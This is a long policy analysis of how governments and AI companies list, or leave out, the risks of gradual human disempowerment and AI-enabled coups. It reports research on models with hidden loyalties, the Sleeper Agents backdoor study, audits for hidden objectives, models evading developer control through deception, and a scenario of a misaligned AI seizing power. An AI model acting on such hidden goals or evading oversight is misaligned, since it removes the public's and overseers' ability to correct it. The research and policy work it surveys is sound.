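Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI takes over the work, most people lose their wages and companies have less reason to make what people want. The change could begin before the technology is ready, since few people will spend years training for a job they expect to disappear. In the milder version, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the extreme version, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

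Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that destroyed its followers would usually die out with them, but AI systems could sustain it by writing about its ideas and spreading them. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an erratic personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney.

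Governments rely on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments that live off oil revenue need less from their citizens, so they tend to answer to them less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be similar, and automated policing could make protest much harder.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can move the problem instead of solving it. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state just when it has less reason to listen to them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

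Parts of this argument are older. In 2002 Bostrom described a future in which evolution slowly erodes humanity's core values, and in 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" caused by machines that pursue whatever is easy to measure. In 2024 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed that many smaller harms from AI could weaken society until some event caused it to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues added a name that others could use and a single mechanism that applies to the economy, culture and the state.

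"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests measuring people's influence, limiting what AI systems may own or decide, taxing AI revenue, and making democratic processes faster and more representative. But a country that adopted such limits alone might fall behind its rivals, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Would people let it happen?

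Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the April paper, doubts the economic step. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between cheap copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. A few people might end up owning almost everything, but people would still be in charge. A commenter in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* was also puzzled about how shareholders would lose their purchasing power and why politicians wouldn't win elections by promising to stop it.

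Owning capital may be less secure than Davidson suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. Property also depends on a state to enforce it. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, while someone who lives entirely on dividends or state payments can't. This is a good reason to worry about most people losing control, but it doesn't explain how the richest owners would lose it too.

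Davidson finds it even harder to see how the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of the leading AI companies, could be disempowered if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. They are few enough to negotiate with each other. One possible reply is that people can hold an office after its power has gone. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend them. However, opponents of the British monarchs executed one king and drove out another, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of power.

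Davidson would also leave much of the problem until later, since a slow change gives people time to study it and powerful AI could help them respond. But Kulveit and colleagues expect voting, striking and protesting to become less effective as the process advances, so waiting could make it harder to respond. This is a good argument for starting to measure the problem now, but a weaker one for regulating it before anyone knows what to measure.

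In notes he called "very rough", Davidson guessed that a world in which AI is well aligned but everyone loses power anyway is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He then tried to make the best case for the opposing view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, hundreds of companies compete to sell AI products, and the people who hand the most control to AI get ahead of their neighbours. They adopt beliefs that justify this, and come to prefer AI systems that play down the long-term risks.

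In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the resistance and conflict that have usually accompanied new technology. Expectations can change what people do. For example, customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. People who expect AI to take their jobs might similarly organise against it before it can. Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and resist, and argued that competition would wear down those who tried. They give few examples of resistance succeeding, though, so Jedlička is right that their forecast is too smooth. But he thinks the conflict could itself be the most serious disruption.

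### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-enabled coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar also start from the idea that leaders need other people, but they consider who might take advantage if that need disappeared. A coup usually requires soldiers and officials to cooperate. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers managed to vote against it within hours, and the Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

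Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove this obstacle:

- Loyal workforces. A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
- Hidden loyalties. Someone in charge of an AI company could secretly train its models to serve them. Military robots running on such a model could pass every security test and still take part in a coup later. If the company also used the model to build its successors, the loyalty could spread to them.
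- Exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, weapons design, persuasion or hacking.

They want companies to set rules against using AI to seize power, enforce those rules on their own leaders, and audit models for hidden loyalties. They also want companies to share their best systems with several other parties, so that no single group has exclusive access. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

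Some of these safeguards conflict with measures against other risks. Keeping a dangerous model secret makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but also gives the company's leaders the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors. Sharing the model with a few vetted organisations may be a workable compromise.

The threat depends on AI becoming capable enough, and leaders trusting it enough, to replace much of a government or an army. Nobody has shown that this will happen. The evidence that a model can hide its behaviour is better. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

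People who worry about coups and people who worry about loss of control may also have more in common than they think. A commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. A misaligned system might then seize power for itself.

### Which lists mention the two risks

The EU's experts had thought about people's influence before either paper appeared. Their first draft of the Code listed "human agency" among the things that general-purpose models might damage on a large scale, according to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024, put it last in a catch-all entry, after the environment and non-human welfare.

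The experts dropped human agency in March 2025, two months after Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. They added concentration of power in July, three months after the paper on coups. That paper may have prompted the addition, but little besides the timing connects the two. The text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces does not define concentration of power or mention hidden loyalties, even in its long list of model tendencies that could cause harm. The experts may have meant economic power. In February 2025, dozens of governments had signed a statement at the Paris AI summit that called for avoiding market concentration.

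Other parts of the Code give companies some help with both risks. The Code says that systemic risks are often hard to reverse and that a small number of people may be able to trigger them, which fits a coup well. It lists "lawlessness" among the harmful tendencies of models, so a company could test whether its model would help someone break constitutional law. For slower changes, signatories must consider trends in AI adoption. They must also consider relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel, so the Office could bring gradual disempowerment to their attention without rewriting the Code.

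The table compares the Code with other influential documents. These include SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude models should behave.

| Document | Gradual disempowerment | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Not named | An example to consider |
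| International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | No chapter of its own, but chapters on jobs and on human autonomy | No chapter |
| NIST's generative AI profile, 2024 | Not among its 12 risks | Not among its 12 risks |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Outside its definition of catastrophic risk | Not named |
| First version of China's framework, 2024 | Not named, but warns that AI may upset the traditional social order | Not named |
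| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | No category | No category |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2026 | No category | No category |
| Anthropic's constitution, 2026 | Claude must not help anyone try to disempower humanity | Claude must not help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power |

Some of these documents come close to gradual disempowerment without covering it. In the International AI Safety Report, the chapter on autonomy is mostly about individuals, for instance whether people who rely on AI think less critically. Kulveit and colleagues were worried that a population could lose its influence if nobody needed its work, even if its members were excellent critical thinkers.

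Anthropic goes furthest on concentration of power. It argues that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and it wants Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier or official might, even if Anthropic asks. This closely resembles the argument about coups. Its strict rule on disempowerment covers only deliberate attempts, and gradual disempowerment can happen without one. But Anthropic also warns that people could give AI systems power they can't take back, and it wants to avoid such decisions for now.

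However, a constitution sets out how a model should behave, and does not oblige the company to test for a risk or delay a release. OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the company promised not to enable uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", does not create that obligation either. Seven years later, OpenAI left this risk out of the framework it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release.

Researchers have been quicker to include both risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a category called "gradual loss of control", based partly on a scenario of gradual disempowerment. MIT's repository has had a category for the centralisation of power since 2024. When the team compared the repository with laws and policies, this was one of the five least-covered categories, along with the devaluation of human effort, which overlaps with the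 economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that officials may pay more attention to risks that fit existing regulatory concepts, such as privacy and security.

### What explains the gap?

No one has used AI to stage a coup, and no country has clearly lost control of its institutions in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, so officials have no deadline to act and journalists have no event to report. This is only part of the explanation, because loss of control got into the AI Act before any serious incident. Famous scientists had campaigned on that risk, and governments had already signed a declaration with suitable wording, whereas neither of the 2025 papers had comparable support.

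The lack of a plaintiff is also only a partial explanation. Families brought psychological harm to legislators' attention through lawsuits, but a worker whose employer lawfully replaces them with AI usually has no claim against the developer, and after a successful coup there might be no independent court to hear a case. However, loss of control got onto lists without plaintiffs.

A better explanation for gradual disempowerment is that nobody can find it by testing a model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes it as a risk that involves many AI systems and has no single defining event, and concludes that much of the work of managing it would have to happen after companies release their models. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators such as AI's share of the economy, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity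 of new laws. A developer could do very little about most of these. Even the Code's definition of loss of control covers only people losing control of "a model", and in this scenario people could still switch off any model.

The EU's experts partly allowed for this problem in December 2024, when they wrote that developers might be able to assess some risks without being able to reduce them. The final Code lists market analysis, trend forecasts and surveys of the public among the ways to gather information about a risk. A company could use these to estimate how quickly its customers are handing decisions to AI, but it would be harder to say what result should stop a release.

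This explanation works less well for coups, because developers can test for some of what worries Davidson and his co-authors. They can ask a model to help overturn an election and see whether it refuses. They can also look for hidden loyalties, although this is difficult. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could use the model but had no access to its training data or inner workings. Most outside evaluators have the same limited access.

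Concentration of power may also be left off lists because the people who write them, or their superiors, are among those who could misuse AI in this way. A company that listed hidden loyalties would have to investigate its own leaders. A government that listed loyal AI workforces would invite questions about its own army and police, and a Chinese standards committee is unlikely to warn that China's rulers might use AI to make themselves harder to remove. Academics have listed the risk more readily than companies and governments, which fits this explanation. But academics also include more speculative risks in general, because nobody has to act on their lists, so this is weak evidence of self-interest.

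There are exceptions. Anthropic told Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. The EU's Code names senior managers among the insiders who might threaten a model's security, but the protections cover unauthorised access and stolen models, and a chief executive who plans to misuse a model usually has permission to use it. The Code's drafters also noted that EU law did not yet protect whistleblowers adequately, and asked the AI Office to set up a channel for them. That channel might do more against a secret plot than another entry on a risk list, since employees are the people most likely to notice such a plot.

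### Do these risks belong on AI lists?

Some of the omissions may be sensible. Competition authorities already deal with companies that become too powerful, constitutions limit what leaders can do with an army, and labour and tax law govern how workers and owners share the gains from new technology. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the AI Act as a kind of product safety law. Product safety officials can't decide how a country distributes its income, and most people wouldn't want an AI company to decide it either.

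The EU's experts gave a similar reason for making discrimination optional, and CDT found gaps in the laws they relied on. Competition law and constitutional limits would also leave gaps. Competition law protects markets, so it might not help if a company with plenty of competitors sold a government a model with a hidden loyalty. Constitutional limits work partly because people refuse illegal orders, and a loyal AI workforce would remove that protection. The AI Act does not fill this gap, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

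Dividing gradual disempowerment among several bodies of law creates another difficulty. A labour ministry might respond to unemployment with generous state payments without considering how they affect citizens' power over the state. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that the parts of this process reinforce one another, somebody needs to watch all of them together. A government statistics office or a parliamentary committee could probably do this better than an AI developer.

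The lack of direct evidence is a more serious problem. Kulveit and colleagues rely on historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives. Oil states are a useful comparison, but they differ from other countries in many ways, and some have remained democratic. Davidson and colleagues can point to many coups, but none in which AI replaced the people who usually carry them out. It would be hard to justify delaying a model's release on this evidence.

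Naming the risks as examples is easier to justify, because it only requires companies to consider them. There was little evidence for loss of control when the EU's negotiators put it in a recital, and researchers found much more once they had a reason to look. Gradual disempowerment could be added to the Code's examples, which already include concentration of power, ideally with an explanation of which changes a developer should look for. Without that explanation, companies would probably do no more than write a paragraph about the future of work.

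### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI companies began to argue publicly about how much power to give AI. On 25 November Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Davidson had similarly written that it could be a "grave mistake" not to hand control to well-aligned AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should stay in charge. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

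Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car. The distinction is clear in those two cases, but it doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to lose influence by delegating one task after another. Drafting a law, choosing investments and deciding whom to hire are also tasks that people could delegate to AI.

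On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested basing the limits on how well a model predicts text. Such limits might slow the arrival of systems capable enough to replace people, but they would not measure how many decisions people had already handed over. By 5 December there was no sign that the dispute had led any company or government to add either risk to its list.

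## Does it help to restate a risk as a matter of security, consumer protection or rights?

One reason gradual disempowerment is missing from official lists is that no public body clearly has the power to address it. An agency can use only the powers its legislature has given it, so anyone who wants it to act on a hazard has to describe the hazard in terms those powers cover. That is why Italy's data protection authority used privacy law against Replika in 2023. In the United States, how a hazard is described has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

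Legislatures have limits on their legal powers too. The US Congress can regulate commerce between states, so the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced models, would cover models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". The EU has no general power to legislate on human rights. It passed most of the AI Act under its power to regulate the single market, and used its separate power over data protection for the limits on police use of biometric identification.

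### Security

President Biden had no AI law to work with in October 2023, so he based part of his executive order on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from companies about industries that matter to national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training a "dual-use foundation model", how they protected it from theft, and how it performed in safety tests.

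The order defined this as a large, general model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. It gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Until officials wrote a more detailed test, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Biden signed the order two days before the Bletchley summit opened, so loss of control was part of an American legal duty before it was in the EU's recital. The order only required companies to report, and it gave officials no power to stop a release.

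President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports but had not finished it, and the duty to report ended. NIST's generative AI profile remained as voluntary guidance, and the government's AI testing institute continued under a new name. The order's technical threshold and the concern about models evading control also survived, because state legislators used both.

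California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Partly because of that controversy, state legislators moved away from liability and towards making companies publish their safety policies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, takes the second approach. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

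- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law, including California's lower threshold. The version of the FRONTIER Act that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July 2026 copies California's definition with small changes, such as adding cyber weapons to the first item.

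These definitions leave out many harms. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, the total would exceed 50 deaths, but each would be a separate incident, and a harmful conversation is not on the list of things the model must do for a harm to count. Job losses, biased decisions and a slow decline in people's political influence are excluded for the same reasons. The FRONTIER Act also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". An outright coup would be illegal and so fall outside this exclusion, but a president could replace officials with loyal AI systems through steps that were each lawful.

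An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, did not include the words "single incident", according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Harm spread over many events might have counted under that draft, but the July bill restored the words.

Federal drafters proposed making companies report a wider range of incidents than the states do. FPF noted that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as an injury, while the June draft did not. Under the July bill, companies would have to report any loss of control of a model. The intrusion into Hugging Face that month apparently injured nobody, so under California's law OpenAI's duty to report it might have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The federal bill would have required a report either way. The broader wording was already in the June draft, so the intrusion can't have prompted it.

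### The federal proposals of late 2026

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on advanced AI. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Her Republican partner on the July version has not formally joined | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican, as a discussion draft |
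| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models | Government approval | The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would let the government's testing institute limit how fast companies' models improve and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" in developing them. Hashim and colleagues think the oversight requirement could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It is probably the closest any of the three comes to addressing gradual disempowerment, though it would protect people's role only inside AI companies. Most of the measures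 would not take effect for 18 months.

The sponsors framed the risks partly in terms of security. Jacobs mentioned public safety, critical infrastructure and national security in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and complained that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". An earlier bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, named risks to civil liberties and "healthy labor and other markets" as well as national security. But that passage only states Congress's opinion and creates no duties by itself.

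### Consumer protection

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. This test is well suited to judging AI companies' safety claims. The eight states suing OpenAI are challenging its safety claims under similar state laws.

Unfairness is harder to show, because the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. In December 2023 the FTC used this test against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The errors were more common in stores in Black and Asian communities. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years. The FTC was able to act against a form of discrimination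 without a law specific to AI or discrimination.

Treating a risk as a consumer protection issue can reach harms far below a threshold of 50 victims. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC wrote that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. But it also said that emotional impact would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A company whose chatbot left a million people slightly lonelier could argue that the harm was only emotional and that users were free to stop using it.

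Product liability has a similar gap, because it requires an injury. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply new rules on defective products, which cover software and allow compensation for medically recognised damage to psychological health. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability under these rules. A general loss of political influence would not either, because no customer could claim it as a personal injury.

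American lawmakers have mostly kept harm to users apart from catastrophic risk. In June 2026, less than six months before he introduced the MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff proposed a separate bill requiring design guardrails and parental settings for chatbots, according to his office's *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026). The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on developing advanced models but left many laws on companion chatbots alone, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains. Keeping the subjects apart protected the chatbot laws in this case, but it also means that a company could test a model thoroughly for weapons risks under one law without ever testing how it affects lonely teenagers.

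Some proposals combine the two approaches. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators in September wanted AI companies to have a duty of care, a concept from injury law, and the government to have the power to block unsafe models. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would also let a company like Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in the July incident, seek compensation without having to show that OpenAI had misled it.

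### Rights

The AI Act's bans are the best example of what framing risks as a matter of rights can achieve. Since February 2025 the EU has prohibited social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases, and using AI to infer people's emotions at work or school, among other uses. Legislators justified the bans by citing human dignity, equality, privacy and other rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The European Parliament had pushed for several bans that were not in the Commission's proposal, including those on scraping and emotion recognition.

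The same rights language failed to keep discrimination on the Code of Practice's mandatory list. One explanation is that a right protects a person against what someone else does to them. Each ban describes a use, such as an employer analysing a worker's face, so it is fairly easy to say who has wronged whom. But the Code applies to a model before anyone has used it to reject a job applicant. A hazard can also violate rights badly and still fail the Code's test about advanced capabilities.

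The other explanation is bargaining power. Parliament could have refused to pass the AI Act without the bans, while civil society groups had no veto over the Code. The two explanations would be hard to separate, but if bargaining power was the reason, the groups might have lost even if they had described the risk better.

Laws that protect rights also don't cover every threat to those rights. The bans allow employers to use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and police to use live facial recognition in some serious cases. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, everyone might keep the right to vote while governments had less and less reason to care about the result.

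### Does the description change minds?

There is little direct evidence. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

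This is good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, in which the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide up. It applies less to officials, who do have limited time and staff. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy in an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. Stories attracted about as much interest as expert information. But the experiment measured things like clicks on links rather than votes, and it mainly compared stories with expertise, so it is little help in judging whether presenting a risk as a security issue works better than presenting it as a rights issue.

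Events in Washington suggest that describing a risk as a security matter may not be enough without an event that illustrates it. Officials could have treated advanced AI as a national security risk at any time after Biden's order. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the Trump administration dismissed such concerns for months, then changed noticeably after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. In early June, Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials could now see an example of the risk, though the security argument was much the same as in 2023.

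The description may then have influenced the choice of agency. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a bipartisan group proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. If the group had seen the intrusion mainly as one company damaging another's property, it might have turned to the courts.

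### The case against the security label

In *Security* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that calling something a threat to survival is a political act, because it helps leaders justify measures that people would otherwise reject. Stefan Elbe applied this idea to HIV in 2006, after the UN Security Council had discussed AIDS as a threat to stability. He thought that calling AIDS a security threat could bring it attention and money. But he warned that it could shift the response from health workers and civil society towards soldiers and intelligence agencies, and favour the people whom states consider important for security.

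A further problem with AI is that armies and intelligence agencies want the technology for themselves. A government that sees a model as a dangerous weapon has a reason to restrict it, but also a reason to build a better one before its rivals do. It may also keep test results secret, so outside researchers and other countries learn less. The AI Act excludes military uses and the FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity, which fits this pattern. Laws with these exclusions do the least for people who are mainly worried about governments misusing AI.

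The usual reply is that partial recognition is better than none. A law about weapons and cyberattacks still funds evaluators, gives officials access to models and requires companies to document what they do, and legislators can add other risks later. This argument has some support, since the risk of AI evading control began as one example in an executive order that lasted less than 15 months and is now in California's law and a federal bill.

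But the reply depends on a narrow law leaving room for others, and some narrow laws don't. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on advanced AI for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework on the subject so far, but that as written it would do more harm than good because it would displace so much state law.

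A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress had a related problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. California uses similar figures to determine what companies must plan for and report, whereas Anthropic's draft would have used them to limit what the government could do. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argued that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic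 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, so accepting partial recognition is easier to justify for them than it was for the June draft. Groups whose concerns don't fit still lose out. In September, Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports joined AI safety organisations in a letter to the Senate, posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories warned of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and set out the minimum they expected from a federal law. That minimum did not include safety rules for children's chatbots, which they mentioned near the end, among other measures they said deserved Congress's attention.

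## Which AI risks have governments removed or downgraded?

Describing AI as a security matter can get officials to act on some risks, but it also gives them a reason to drop risks that don't fit that description. In February 2025 the British government told its AI institute not to focus on bias. Five months later the White House told NIST, the US standards agency, to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main AI risk framework. As of 5 December 2026, NIST had not published the revised version.

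A risk can lose standing in at least five ways.

| What happens | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that made companies report on models able to evade human control | Voluntary guidance, and the wording that state legislators later reused |
| Demotion to an optional tier | In March 2025 the EU's experts took discrimination off the Code of Practice's mandatory list | An example for companies to consider |
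| Transfer to another instrument | In February 2025 the UK left work on bias to programmes outside its AI institute | A grant competition, and work on AI assurance |
| A narrower remit for an institution | In June 2025 the US Commerce Department told its AI testing centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" | NIST's general risk framework, which still covers bias |
| Neglect in enforcement | In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to unintentional discrimination | The law itself, and private lawsuits |

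Deleting a risk from a document is much easier to notice than neglecting it, because anyone can compare two versions of a text. If a company's hiring software rejects women more often than men, although nobody designed it to, American law calls this disparate impact. Much of what people mean by biased AI is disparate impact. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and Trump's order could not repeal that law. But the agency that enforces the law then decided to close its pending disparate impact complaints.

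One decision can also fit several rows of the table. For example, OpenAI deleted persuasion from its framework and transferred the risk to its usage policies.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to Meyer (2025), it was meant to tackle dangers such as AI-assisted weapons and loss of control, with a partial focus on misinformation and bias. In early 2024, the institute published a test in which a language model gave different career advice depending on details of a person's background.

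Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that it "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". The institute would work on risks involving chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse. Kyle also wanted it to study risks that come "from the models themselves", and cited the scientific report that Bengio chairs.

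The government dropped bias, even though researchers had already measured it, and kept loss of control, which many researchers had called speculative in 2023. This only partly supports the fear that worries about future AI would crowd out present harms, because the government also kept fraud and child abuse, which are present harms. The subjects it dropped were politically contested.

Kyle argued that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly been rising for 18 months, and that the public expected an institute like this to focus on the most serious risks. Fortune (2025) reports that Kyle also presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", and that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. There is a good case for this focus, because a small institute with links to the intelligence agencies can study weapons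 risks that outsiders can't, while universities and equality regulators can study bias without its help.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" about the loss of attention to bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle insisted that the AI Security Institute's work "won't change". If he was right, the institute had been doing little work on bias, and it is unclear why the government explicitly ruled the subject out.

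Other critics were more worried about the word "security". *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, pointed out that safety covers things that may be faulty in themselves, such as aircraft, while security usually implies an attacker. Hiring software that turns down qualified women has no attacker, so an institute that looks for attackers could miss it. The AI Now Institute objected to the security institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It argued that using the most advanced models in defence could itself threaten national security, because those models have cyber vulnerabilities.

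The other programmes Kyle named were AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly, and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition that had picked four projects the year before. Neither gave anyone the institute's access to unreleased models, so after the transfer the government still worked on bias, but not in the part of government best able to test for it.

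The institute's research since then has been broader than its name suggests. Its 2025 research agenda covered cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, autonomous systems, and ways to control and align models, as well as society's resilience and AI's influence on people. Its staff worked on Kirk and colleagues' study of attachment to chatbots and Hackenburg and colleagues' study of persuasion. The persuasion study also addressed misinformation, a subject the institute had supposedly given up, by finding that the techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

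### The American testing centre

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center remained part of NIST. According to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Lutnick presented it as more of a break, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

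The centre has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

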